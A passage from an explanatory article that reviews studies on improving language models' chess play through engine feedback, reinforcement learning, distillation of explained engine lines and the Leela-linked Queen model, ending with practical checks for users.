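For RedPajama and OpenLLaMA, general models with little chess ability, feedback clearly helped more than extra tries alone. Tang concludes that a verifier can provide much of the benefit of chess training with far fewer resources.

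The gain in legal moves is convincing, but the gain in best moves may not involve any chess skill. In one of Tang's printed examples, the model's first move was legal but wrong, and the program replied that the position was mate in one and listed the 32 other legal moves. A program that picked nine different moves from that list at random would find the mate 28% of the time. In his other example, the list has 50 moves, and if only one is right, nine random picks would find it 18% of the time. RedPajama's 21.2% lies between these figures. The experiment therefore shows that RedPajama could use the list to produce legal moves and keep trying, but not that it used the feedback to understand the position.

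The engine also does the hardest part, which is identifying the right move and rejecting the others. Scoring the ten tries without feedback also relies on an engine or a known solution, because a user who received ten different moves would not know which to play. Stockfish alone found the right move in every position, even when given only 0.05 seconds.

ChessGPT-Base, which is RedPajama trained further on chess text, scored 25 points lower with feedback than without. Tang suggests that a verifier adds less when a model has already learned part of the information the verifier provides. That could explain a small benefit, but not a lower score. Perhaps the error messages and long lists of moves made the prompt look less like the chess text ChessGPT had learned from, while ten separate tries without feedback let it produce several of its own likely moves. An experiment that supplied the list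 of moves from the start and left out the engine's verdict would help separate these effects.

### Rewarding good moves

Developers can train a model to choose better moves instead of correcting it during play. Hwang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to give answers like the high-scoring ones. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 and one of Llama 3.1, with three to eight billion parameters, on 19,200 puzzle positions.

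For each position, the model wrote eight answers, and the training method compared them with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely. If all eight answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing about which move was better. This is a serious problem when the only reward is one point for the best move. A model with a 2% chance of finding that move will miss it in all eight answers 85% of the time (0.98⁸). With this reward, the smaller Qwen model and the Llama model made no progress.

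The second kind of reward gave partial credit. The reward was the estimated chance of winning after each suggested move, calculated by the chess network from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, which was trained on Stockfish's scores. This estimate does not depend on how often people play a move, so rewards like this should directly weaken the habit of suggesting familiar moves that do not fit the position.

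The rewards improved the models, but only until they solved 25% to 30% of puzzles. Chess models rated 1800 solve 66.5%, and the network that supplied the rewards solves 95.4%. In another experiment, Hwang and colleagues showed two of the models about 1,000 examples of reasoning by OpenAI's o3 before the reward training. Both wrote longer and more orderly analyses, but neither solved more puzzles, and Llama solved fewer.

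To find out why, the researchers tested the models before any chess training. Given a position and one to five moves, six models had to write the resulting position in FEN, and all scored 0%. When asked to choose the better of two moves, the versions trained to follow instructions scored between 52.0% and 53.7%, barely above guessing. Hwang and colleagues conclude that rewards mainly strengthen abilities a model already has, and that these models had learned too little chess beforehand.

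That fits the results, but the evidence has gaps. If one wrong character in the FEN line counts as a failure, a model could score 0% even if it reproduced part of the board correctly. The training was also short, at 150 steps, and covered each position only once. The results show how far this method took small models, and larger ones with more chess knowledge might get further.

### Learning from explained engine lines

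The C1-4B model got further after its developers first taught it more chess. Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, started from a Qwen model with four billion parameters that solved almost none of their puzzles. (The first author, Zhenwei Tang, is not the Tang who tested the verifier.) They trained it in two stages:

1. Stockfish found the best line in about 39,000 puzzles. Gemini 3 Flash, which received the line and the puzzle's theme, explained the solution in a few sentences as if it were working it out, and the small model learned to produce these explanations.
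2. The model then tried new puzzles and received a reward only when its first move matched Stockfish's.

| Share of first moves correct | After explanations | After rewards | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner puzzles | 51% | 65% | 88% |
| Intermediate puzzles | 30% | 39% | 86% |
| Advanced puzzles | 30% | 39% | 70% |
| Expert puzzles | 26% | 22% | 44% |
| All 900 puzzles | 40.9% | 48.1% | 75.4% |

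The last row also includes 500 puzzles selected by theme. C1-4B beat Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote its explanations but scored 40.8%. Most of the gain came from the explanations, and it grew from about 20% with 8,000 examples to 40.9% with 39,000. This supports the view that the models in the earlier experiment lacked chess knowledge. However, the two studies' scores are not comparable, because Hwang and colleagues required every move of a solution, while C1-4B had to find only the first.

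The rewards did not help on expert puzzles, where correct answers fell from 26 to 22 out of 100, a drop that could be chance. When the researchers used mainly hard puzzles for the reward stage, overall accuracy rose by only 1.1 points instead of 7.2. They suspect that Gemini's explanations were less reliable for hard puzzles, so the small model had learned poor reasoning from them.

C1-4B's prompt listed every piece with its square and every legal move, because the researchers wanted to test chess reasoning separately from reading FEN. The reward depended only on the move, so a correct move earned full reward even if the reasoning was false. KinGPT scored higher on the same kinds of puzzle without writing any reasoning, so a good score did not require it.

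Later tests suggest that C1-4B learned to solve puzzles rather than to play chess. Bhaskar and colleagues counted a move as a mistake if it lowered the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. C1-4B avoided a mistake in 43.2% of tactical puzzles but only 38.8% of positions from ordinary games, while every other model they tested did better in ordinary positions than in puzzles. A puzzle always has a winning move, so training only on puzzles could replace a model's habit of suggesting familiar moves with a habit of looking for a winning move in every position.

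### Queen

Bhaskar and colleagues took a different approach with Queen, released in October 2026, which connects a general language model, SmolLM3, to Leela's neural network. Leela's network processes the position, and extra layers let the language model use the network's activations as it generates text. Queen does not search through moves when it plays.

The first stage of training taught the language model to read those activations. A program generated questions such as which pieces stand on the g-file, which captures are possible and what attacks a square after several more moves. In the final tests, the model correctly answered at least 96% of the questions of each type. It then learned the format of an explanation from about 8,400 examples written by GPT-5.6 Sol.

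In the main stage, the model suggested three moves for a position and analysed the position after each one. Another language model combined these analyses into a single explanation. If Stockfish rated the combined line higher than the original, the explanation was added to the training data. This taught the model to immediately give answers that had previously required looking a move ahead. After seven rounds, its estimated rating had risen from 1782 to 2697, compared with 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

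Leela's network alone has a rating of 2987 in the paper, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026). Bhaskar and colleagues trained a separate version of Queen without the network and compared it with an early version rated 1782. The article says that removing the network lowers Queen's rating by 2,183 points, to 514, but the experiment does not show this because the network was never removed from the finished Queen. The version without the network lost all 32 of its games, against opponents rated at least 1978, so its rating of 514 is not a normal measurement. C1-4B also lost all its games and received the same rating.

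The share of tactical puzzles in which the first move avoided a mistake is more informative:

| Early version of Queen | Mistake avoided |
|---|---|
| Complete | 73.9% |
| Without Leela's network | 9.7% |
| With the network, but without the board questions | 1.3% |

The version without Leela's network received a written list of every piece and its square and trained on the same board questions, but it still played badly. Information about where the pieces stood was therefore not enough for good play. The last row shows that the network did not help until the language model had learned to read it.

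The experiment does not identify which information from Leela produced the result. The network represents both the pieces and which moves look good, so Queen could be repeating Leela's top-ranked move. To test this, the researchers took 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value. Queen chose Leela's top-ranked move in 46.2% of them and another of its top five in 39.1%. The researchers conclude that Queen does not simply copy the network. But the choice hardly matters in these positions, and Queen might still follow Leela when only one move works.

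The rating is based on four games against each of eight engines, so its margin of error is roughly 100 points or more, which is too small to explain Queen's lead over the general models. Every game began from one of two common openings, so the rating is weak evidence of how well a model plays in unfamiliar positions.

Bhaskar and colleagues only partly tested the accuracy of the explanations. They used Stockfish to check the recommended moves and the lines that followed. In ordinary positions, 97.1% of Queen's first moves avoided a mistake, but only 66.6% of its full lines did. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the written reasons with access to Stockfish's analysis. It gave Queen an average of 2.76 out of 5 for using chess ideas correctly, compared with 3.61 for its own explanations and 3.30 for Gemini's. On this scale, 3 means that an explanation is generally correct but contains serious false claims.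 As Novaknown points out, no human players judged the explanations.

In one of the paper's examples, Queen recommends a sensible queen move but describes a black knight on f8 as "still on its starting square", although Black's knights start on b8 and g8. The engine network made the moves much better, but the explanations could still be wrong about the board.

### What a user can do

A user who wants chess advice from a chatbot can apply some of these findings without programming. The simplest change is to choose a higher reasoning setting, which greatly reduced GPT-5's losses in the tests by Pleiss and colleagues. Three checks are also useful.

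Before asking for a move, the user can paste in a FEN line, ask the model to list every piece and its square, and compare the answer with a real board. Including the FEN line can also improve play, as it did for o4-mini. If the user has only a list of moves, asking the model to repeat it before answering may help, as it did for GPT-4o in the tests Willison described. If the model puts a piece on the wrong square, that is a reason not to trust its move. A correct list is weaker evidence that the move is good, because GPT-4 described the swapped starting position perfectly and still judged its moves no better than chance.

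**The user can list the opponent's checks and captures after the suggested move.** In the early-queen position, White has four captures after Nf6: Qxf7, Qxe5, Qxh7 and Bxf7. Checking them takes a minute and shows that Qxf7 is checkmate. It is safer to do this on a board as well as asking the model, since the model may leave out the move that matters. The evidence that this improves a chatbot's own choices is weak. Hwang and colleagues told their models to consider the opponent's likely reply to every candidate move, and the models still solved fewer than a third of the puzzles. In the atomic chess experiment, models sometimes found the refutation and played the move anyway. A list of checks and captures also misses other problems, such as a piece that becomes trapped.

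**Running an engine** has the strongest evidence by far. Stockfish is free, and in Tang's test it solved every position in a fraction of a second. The user can enter the suggested move and look at the engine's best reply, which usually shows what the model overlooked. Even if the engine confirms the move, the chatbot's reasons for it may be wrong. To test a claimed threat, the user can play the move on the engine's board, make a harmless reply for the opponent, and then try the threat. In the example from Hebbar and colleagues, this would have shown that the supposed threat, Qh2+, loses the queen.
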